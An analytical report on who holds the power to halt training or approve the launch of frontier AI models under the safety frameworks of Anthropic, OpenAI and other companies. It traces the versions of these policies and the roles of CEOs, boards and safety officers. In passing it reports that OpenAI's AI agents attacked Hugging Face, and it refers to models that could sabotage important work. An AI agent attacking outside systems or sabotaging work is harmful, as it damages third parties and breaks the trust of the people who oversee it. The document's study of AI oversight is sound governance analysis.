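# Who can halt training or approve a launch, according to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

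## What is a frontier safety framework, and what does authority to halt or launch mean?

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy for deciding, based on severe risks from its most capable models, what safeguards they need and whether to keep building or using them. The company describes in advance which abilities it would treat as dangerous (the usual example is real help with making a biological weapon), how it will test for them, and what protections it expects to have ready by the time they appear. Anthropic's version is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta's the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, 12 companies published or updated such documents in 2025. The practice is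 still largely voluntary, although a few governments have started to turn parts of it into law.

For a danger threshold to have any effect, someone must judge that a model has crossed it, and someone must have the authority to act on that judgement. Halt authority is the power to order a stop to a model's training or other development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. Launch authority is the power to approve or refuse a model's deployment, inside or outside the company. A company can give these powers to different people, or put one in writing and leave out the other.

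### How a model is made, and where someone could stop it

Developers first collect, clean and filter data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which gives it broad general knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine this base model in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer, or that a program can check as correct, and penalises others. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then build a usable system around the model, adding filters on its inputs and outputs and often software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. After deployment, they monitor the system and fine-tune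 the model further.

Someone could stop the process at nearly every stage of this sequence, and the stage affects both the cost of stopping and what the person deciding can know. Stopping before pre-training saves the whole cost of the run, but there is no model to test yet, only forecasts from earlier ones. Partway through pre-training, the company can pause and test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. It can decline to put a base model through reinforcement learning, or stop that training midway. It can keep a finished model from its own staff, or let staff use it but not customers. It can also withdraw a model already in use, unless it has let people download the weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned), because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

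In practice the stages overlap, so "before deployment" is not always a clear point in time. It is least clear for internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and think that some may never be deployed externally. Staff can also use versions with fewer restrictions than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request, which frontier companies often use for research and development.

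So it matters what "deployment" covers. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A court or a company might still prefer the narrow reading. A framework that requires someone's approval before deployment has the same ambiguity unless it defines the term.

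### The if-then form

Most early frameworks have the same basic structure. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped to develop the idea, describes it roughly as a commitment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them. For such a commitment to work, the company has to set a capability threshold, evaluate whether a model is near it, put the required safeguards in place, and decide whether to proceed or delay.

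In the essay's weapons example, a model crosses the threshold if it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The imagined person has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. The storage condition still matters after a halt, because stopping a training run leaves a file of weights that a thief could take.

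The most direct way to test whether a model is dangerous would be to have novices use it to make and release a real weapon. Nobody will run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, from laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen down to sets of biology questions. These are usually easier than the real task, so there is some reassurance when a model fails them, but passing them doesn't show that it is dangerous. Developers therefore leave a safety margin and test at intervals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), since superseded, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

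Test results of this kind seldom determine the decision on their own, so the decision deserves as much attention as the threshold. The decision can also differ between launch and further development. Under OpenAI's first framework, as Carnegie Endowment summarised it in 2024, a model still rated "high" after safeguards could not be released but could be developed further. Only a "critical" rating ruled out development as well.

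The form has since loosened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's changelog dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so the policy covered training as well as release from the start. Around the same time, the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it was hosting on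 1 and 2 November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published frameworks by mid-2024.

A few companies already had safety frameworks by 21 May 2024, when sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to set out the processes they would follow if a model reached those thresholds.

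Two of the Seoul commitments bear directly on authority. In the fourth, the companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. In the sixth, they undertake to develop internal governance frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for carrying out the rest. Neither commitment requires a company to identify who judges that mitigations have failed or who orders the halt. A company could apparently satisfy the sixth by appointing a funded risk team with no power over training. The companies also undertake to be publicly transparent about implementation, with exceptions for commercially sensitive information, so even a company that has assigned the power clearly has some room to keep the details private.

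### Five powers that people run together

Suppose evaluators find that a half-trained model does far better than expected on a weapons test. The company has a safety group that advises management, a committee that must approve every launch, and a board that can overturn management's decisions. Training will still continue unless management stops it, because the safety group can only make a recommendation, the committee has no launch to review, and the board has no decision to overturn.

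The example goes wrong because "control" covers at least five separate powers, and the company has handed out three of them.

| Power | What its holder can do | What happens if the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To recommend | Put a view and the evidence to whoever decides | The decider can go ahead, unless the rules make the recommendation a required step |
| To give prior approval | Let a step begin, or refuse it | The step does not begin |
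| To reverse | Undo a decision that someone else has made | The decision stands |
| To order an immediate halt | Stop work already under way | The work continues |
| To permit a restart | Let stopped work resume | The work stays stopped |

A board can overrule a chief executive through either prior approval or reversal, but the two powers differ in timing. A board with prior approval hears about a launch before it happens, while a board with reversal power may hear afterwards, when customers may already have the model or outsiders may have the weights. Reversal is therefore most useful when the step is easy to undo.

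There are good reasons to give the power to halt training and the power to restart it to different people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes this for an imagined government-backed project, under an act of Congress, to build artificial general intelligence. Any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt through a single point of contact, whose job is to execute it. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior sign-off. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to bring the board a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. Halting is presumably made easier than restarting because a mistaken halt of a few hours leaves some chips idle, whereas a mistaken restart could do much more harm. Companies don't have to copy this arrangement, but any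 rule about pausing is incomplete until it covers who may end the pause.

### What the verbs do, and what silence does

Small changes in a framework's wording can change who has the power to halt or launch. A hypothetical clause might read, "The Safety Committee reviews the risk assessment before the company deploys a model above the threshold." The committee must see the assessment before deployment, but it can't stop the launch, even if every member thinks it reckless. If the clause instead said that the committee "oversees the process by which" the company deploys the model, the committee might not see the assessment before launch, since it could oversee the process by reading a quarterly summary. If the committee "may block deployment", it has the power to stop a launch but no duty to use it, so the launch goes ahead if the members never meet. Only wording such as "the company will not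 deploy the model until the Safety Committee approves" makes the committee's approval a condition of launch.

Even a commitment worded with "will" can leave out who must act. An engineer who reads "The company will pause training if safeguards are not ready" learns that training should pause, but not whom at the company to call.

Real policies mix these verbs. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic uses "approving", "overseeing" and "share their decision(s)" for different people at different points. Sharing a decision with people does not by itself give them a veto.

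When a framework doesn't make clear who can halt training, training usually continues, because a run that has started goes on until someone interrupts it. A release requires someone to act, so a model usually stays unreleased if the framework doesn't make clear who can approve its launch. Internal use probably falls somewhere in between, because staff may already have access to a model for testing and can come to rely on it without anyone making a formal decision.

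A company can choose a different default. It could require fresh approval at fixed checkpoints, so that a training run stops unless someone renews it. It could also shift the burden of proof, as Anthropic did in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Under that version, if Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it and apply stronger safeguards.

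### Named, implied or absent

Each of the five powers can be named, implied or absent in a framework. A power is named if the text explicitly gives it to an identified person or body. It is implied if the text commits the company to an outcome that somebody would have to order, or describes a role that makes little sense without the power, but never assigns it. It is absent if nothing in the text supports it. Someone at the company may still hold a power that is absent from the text. For example, a chief executive can presumably tell engineers to stop a run under ordinary managerial authority. But the company has then made no public commitment that an employee, a regulator or a journalist could hold it to. Naming a power in the text also doesn't show that its holder has ever used it.

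*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a similar close reading, scoring frameworks on quoted passages. One company's framework earned 75 percent for its go/no-go protocols, partly because it says that "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" if security falls short. The same framework earned zero for naming the people who own each risk. Both scores seem fair. The quoted sentence requires a pause but doesn't say who must order it, so the power to halt is only implied.

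The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, now superseded, shows how the test applies to the five powers. If a model reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise early-warning tests. This implies a power to halt, but the framework does not specify who could order a halt or choose the alternative. A promise to "formulate a response plan" at most implies a power to recommend, and the plan has no stated author. The company required safeguards to meet a target before the strongest deployments, which implies an approver without identifying one. The framework does not mention reversal. A hold would presumably end once the mitigations were ready, but the framework does not identify who would certify that they were.

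## Who decides under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, two people decide whether the risks of the company's models are acceptable: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that elects directors, normally learn of the decision afterward. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on what its competitors are doing.

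Earlier versions also committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with narrower ones that depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors.

### Who approves a Risk Report

The main decision in version 3.4 is whether to approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model, plus any internal model that the company judges could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by sabotaging important work or by automating AI research. It describes the threats Anthropic considered, the test results, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

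Anthropic's internal experts carry out the assessment and draft a report. Other staff look for gaps in it, and outsiders Anthropic trusts usually comment as well. The draft and comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on "any downstream deployment or development plans". After approving the report, they promptly share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

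The phrase about downstream plans means that the CEO and RSO decide what the company may go on to build and release, in addition to certifying that a document was thorough. It is hard to read "development" as excluding training.

But Anthropic can release a new model without waiting for a Risk Report. The company publishes these reports on a schedule, and most of the models they cover are already in use. If a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of it at release, though version 3.4 of the policy doesn't assign anyone to approve that analysis.

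The rule for internal use is looser. Once Anthropic determines that a model its staff already use could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must describe how the company decided to let staff use the model and discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. The public may therefore read about the decision well after staff have started using the model.

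Risk Reports have to cover only deployed models, so a model still in training comes into scope only if staff begin to use it. The second version of the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, but version 3.4 has no trigger based on how much training a model has had.

| Matter | CEO | RSO | Board | LTBT |
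|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Approves, with the RSO | Approves, with the CEO | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
| Risk Report in which competitors' risks play a major role | Approves | Approves | Must approve | Must approve |
| Single training, internal-use or release decision between reports | Not stated | Approves "relevant" decisions | Not stated | Regular briefings only |
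| Choice of external reviewers | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic consults it | Must approve |
| Order to halt a training run | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Permission to restart one | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### What the RSO approves alone

The RSO has some powers that don't depend on a Risk Report. Anthropic lists six duties and says there may be others. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments", and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The RSO also oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources. The other two duties are handling reports of possible breaches and making judgment calls on what the policy means.

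The Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve development and deployment decisions is the closest thing in the policy to a personal veto. It could apply to starting a pre-training run, putting a base model through reinforcement learning, or giving a finished model to staff. The duty probably covers both public and internal deployment, because elsewhere Anthropic writes "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed" when it means only one of them.

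Version 3.4 does not define which decisions are "relevant" and therefore need the RSO's approval. The RSO interprets the policy, so presumably the RSO decides which ones count. The policy describes approval as part of the RSO's job, but it does not separately forbid Anthropic to start a training run or release a model without it. A reader can infer that rule, since it would be odd to give someone the job of approving decisions that could go ahead without them.

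Someone also has to bring the decision to the RSO. Starting a large training run is plainly a decision, but the engineers running it may not see letting it continue after a worrying test result as one. So the policy gives the RSO a loosely stated power of prior approval, but at most implies a power to halt a run.

### If the CEO and the RSO disagree

Version 3.4 of the policy gives the final determination to "the CEO and RSO" and has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. The most natural reading is that both must agree, so either can hold up a Risk Report by refusing to approve it. This is a safeguard for launches, because an RSO who thinks the risk assessment is inadequate can withhold approval, and plans that depend on that approval should then wait.

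The policy doesn't establish whether the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must both agree to stop a training run or must both agree to continue it. If the RSO wants to stop a run and the CEO doesn't, the run continues under the first rule and stops under the second.

One could also read the clause as leaving the CEO in charge, since the RSO is "a designated member of staff" and staff normally take instructions from the chief executive. But the RSO makes judgment calls about what the policy means, and could rule that it requires both approvals. I doubt such a ruling would stop a CEO who was determined to ignore it, and nothing in the text would force him to accept it.

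The policy does not require a deadlock to go to the board. A Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) who lost an argument could still raise it with the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receives regular briefings on model training, test results and safeguards. But no clause requires those briefings or the board's papers to record the RSO's objection.

### Who holds the post, and who can remove the holder

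Anthropic does not name the RSO in version 3.4, and does not bar the holder from having another job. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI companies, lists "the CSO, CEO, board and LTBT" as having veto points under version 3.0. The CSO appears where one would expect the RSO, which suggests that the chief science officer held both jobs in early 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* identifies the chief science officer as Jared Kaplan. This evidence is not a statement by Anthropic that Kaplan was the RSO, and it does not show who has held the post since.

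A senior scientist serving as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can understand the test results and would be hard for colleagues to mislead or ignore. But the same person may also be responsible for speeding up the research. An RSO with no other job would not have that conflict, but would probably have less standing in an argument with the CEO.

The policy does not state who appoints the RSO, whom the RSO reports to or who can remove one. Its closest provisions are the rules on reporting breaches. Staff must be able to report to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. These rules help the board learn of misconduct by the RSO, but they don't protect an RSO who is doing the job well. Under ordinary corporate authority, the CEO or the board could presumably replace the RSO. If the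 CEO can do so alone, he can end a deadlock by appointing someone who agrees with him.

Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic treats its own chief executive as a possible source of risk. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. This recommendation concerns misuse of a model and does not limit a CEO's authority to approve one.

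### The duty to pause in versions 1 and 2

The first two versions of the policy followed the if-then form. They grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones.

Anthropic originally treated the duty to pause training as a consequence of its other rules. As quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to comply with its safety procedures. It did not specify in that sentence who would order the pause.

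Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed how the company would reach its judgements. According to the policy's changelog, it expanded the RSO's duties and introduced two kinds of document for decision makers: Capability Reports on what a model could do, and Safeguards Reports on the protections around it. It also moved away from having the board approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. That is plausible, but the change removed a chance for the board to influence the result before anyone knew it.

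The commitment still depended on someone judging that a model had crossed a threshold, and this became harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 2.2 of the policy was still in force at the time, and Anthropic replaced it two weeks later.

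### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and moved the company's conditional promises into an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In version 3.4, that appendix describes three situations.

In the first case, Anthropic is in the lead because it has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed to get one. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

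In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. In the third case, a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

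If one careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. The first applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the second only when every competitor is careful. The appendix then requires no delay, however weak Anthropic's own safeguards are. This gap is deliberate, since this situation led the company to rewrite the policy.

The "highly capable" standard is also hard to meet. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research. For the second criterion, Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, so effective compute that would normally grow ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold. A model that could help a well-funded team create a novel biological weapon would not trigger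 either promise to delay unless it also met this standard.

Anthropic decides whether the test is met, and version 3.4 narrowed the test. The company does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing. This change could soon matter. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as they would have without it. Under the July wording, even a full doubling by that measure would not be enough. Progress would also have to be about twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

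The burden of proof has also shifted. The second version put it on Anthropic and called for more protection when in doubt, whereas the appendix requires the company to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement, so the new commitments may not apply when there is doubt.

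### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons for the change. First, pre-set capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial it supported had not settled whether the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the stricter safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

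Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's intent. It instead changed the policy before reaching those levels.

In the policy document, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Kaplan told *Time*, in a remark that PC Gamer quotes, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

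This argument is strongest if a pause by Anthropic would have little effect on others, and if Anthropic uses its position at the frontier to make them safer. Both conditions are hard to check. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", and that it gave up the general promise because it expected that keeping it would become harmful.

Critics mostly object that this makes promises less credible. In an earlier post under the same title, Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old commitments, and that dropping them makes it harder for governments and other companies to trust future ones. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and accepts that the original promises may have been a mistake, but thinks that dropping them does harm even when there are good reasons for it. In his detailed reading of version 3.0, he calls the new document "a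 plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

He also relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low. If Anthropic does not meet them itself, at least while it is in the lead, Wildeford argues, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. The "Anthropic in the lead" commitment partly answers this objection because it requires an argument along the lines of those recommendations, but only for highly capable models and only while the company believes it is in the lead.

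The dispute was still going on in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft AI bill it shared with Congress, included version 3 in a list of complaints, saying it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with his own list of decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including delaying its model Mythos. Such decisions are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't address Calvin's complaint that version 3 no longer obliges them to.

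Version 3.0 drops Anthropic's promise to pause whenever safeguards fall behind, but a promise to delay in specified circumstances remains, and it covers both development and release. Neither promise specifies who would give the order. Some coverage overstated the change, including PC Gamer's report that version 3.0 had dropped explicit references to pausing in favour of softer language.

### When the board and the trust must approve

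Anthropic requires "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Marginal risk is the danger Anthropic adds beyond what other developers' systems already cause. For example, Anthropic might argue that releasing a model changes little because AI systems in general already give dangerous help to people who want to make weapons, and a rival sells a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

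If Anthropic determines that the industry's absolute level of risk is high, and relies even partly on such an argument, the Risk Report must compare the abilities and safeguards of Anthropic's models with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and press for regulation. Approval by the board and the trust is required only if the argument plays a "major role". A report could therefore need the extra analysis but only the approval of the CEO and RSO.

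Version 3.4 does not specify who judges whether the role is major. The CEO and RSO would probably decide, since they receive the draft and the RSO interprets the policy. So the two people who could otherwise approve the report themselves may also decide whether they need anyone else's approval. Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which provides some check because any of them could object that the argument relies on competitors more than the company admits.

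The trigger also depends on the kind of argument Anthropic makes, not on how dangerous the models are. If the CEO and RSO concluded that a model carried a high absolute risk but that its medical benefits were worth it, the clause would not require the report to go to the board or the trust, because the argument doesn't rely on competitors. A less dangerous model would need their approval if Anthropic defended it mainly by pointing to a rival. Perhaps Anthropic singled out marginal risk because "someone else would do it anyway" is an especially tempting argument for a company under commercial pressure. But a decision to accept high risk for large benefits seems to need a second opinion at least as much.

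When the clause applies, both the board and the LTBT must approve, so either can refuse. This is the only point in the policy where either has something like a veto over the company's decision to go ahead. Mowshowitz says the board and trust have veto points "on big capabilities advances", but that is too broad for the current text, because a big advance that Anthropic defends without reference to competitors does not need their approval.

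The policy should also be clearer about what a refusal would stop. The board and the LTBT approve the report, which mostly covers models already in use. If the LTBT refused, Anthropic could not treat the report as approved, and its plans to "move forward" ought to wait. But the clause doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw a released model or stop a training run in progress while the two bodies deliberate. Their prior approval covers only future steps, and the policy gives them no power to reverse steps the company has already taken.

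### What versions 3.1 and 3.2 added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April. In explaining the change, Anthropic wrote that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. It said this clarified what was already true under version 3.0. In version 3.4, Anthropic goes slightly further, promising to "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in cases the appendix does not cover.

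The clause gives nobody a veto, because it doesn't identify who would choose to pause or oblige anyone to do so. It does rule out the argument that, because the policy lists occasions for a pause, it forbids pausing on other occasions. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has since delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a proactive step.

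In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry should slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Because he is one of the two people who make the final determination, these views are probably a better guide to when a halt would happen than the April clause. But he gives no test for when the company would conclude that AI can't be built safely.

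Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. The trust can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic selects the reviewers subject to the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. An external review is mandatory when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board and the trust can decide that the redactions are that extensive, but Anthropic decides whether the models are highly capable.

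The trust can veto Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. It could, for instance, reject a firm that depended on Anthropic for its income, although under the policy Anthropic is already supposed to avoid such reviewers. This veto does not extend to launches. Reviewers see the report within a week of its going to the board and trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Deployment does not have to wait for their comments, and a reviewer who disagrees with the report can say so publicly but cannot stop deployment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and trust do their own reviews, which would give both bodies an independent opinion to read before they approved a marginal-risk report.

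### The trust's power over the board

The LTBT's largest power comes from outside the policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a special class of stock that generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to be independent, with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the filing that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it elects.

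That route is probably too slow for a training run that needs to stop immediately. It could matter a great deal over several months, because a board that lost confidence in the CEO's handling of risk could presumably replace him, and a new CEO could work with the RSO differently. The board also has a safety and risk committee, but Version 3.4 assigns it no role. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

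The people who propose a decision are not fully separate from those who check it. Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs it. When a marginal-risk report needs the board's approval, he will already have approved it as CEO, and the policy does not require him to abstain. The trust's separate approval is therefore more independent than the board's, although the trust also elects most of the directors.

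According to the filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Under Version 3.4, however, the founders could not approve a Risk Report if the trust refused to. The board could amend this approval requirement, and would only have to consult the trust to do so.

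## Who decides under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the recommendation, and the board of directors can reverse that decision. The framework gives nobody below the board a power comparable to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who can probably hold up a decision by refusing to approve it.

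Most of these rules concern launches. For training, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches the highest danger level before the company has worked out what protections the model would need. This is a blunter instruction than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but the framework doesn't specify who gives the order.

### Which version is in force

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The main reasons it gave were that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that early evidence suggested its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) called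 the planned change a rewrite.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by the third week of November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. It uses the existing threshold and links to *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 post introducing version 2. OpenAI gave a second model the same rating on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. As far as the public can tell, version 2 is therefore still in force, though OpenAI's staff may already be following newer internal rules.

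OpenAI promised in version 2 to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it, so leaving the text unchanged for 19 months doesn't break that promise. OpenAI also wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. Astra then reached that level, apparently before any such update. OpenAI hadn't committed to making the update, but version 2 left most of the detail about Critical models to it.

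OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The companion document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment. That single page contains nearly all of OpenAI's published rules on who decides.

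### From test results to a decision

The process in version 2 usually starts with a planned deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI intends to release, and any agentic system (one that can carry out long tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it. It also covers large changes to how an existing model can be used, such as releasing its weights. If staff can't tell whether the framework applies to a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

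Evaluators first run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a danger threshold. The evaluators compile the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the SAG, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve laboratory trials with human participants, or outside experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the test scores don't automatically decide the outcome.

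If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release. A limited release might mean access only for vetted security researchers.

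All three options are about a proposed deployment, and none is a recommendation to stop training. The SAG can also recommend "longer-term changes or investments", and its members are free to advise a halt. But OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, and stopping a large training run would be very disruptive.

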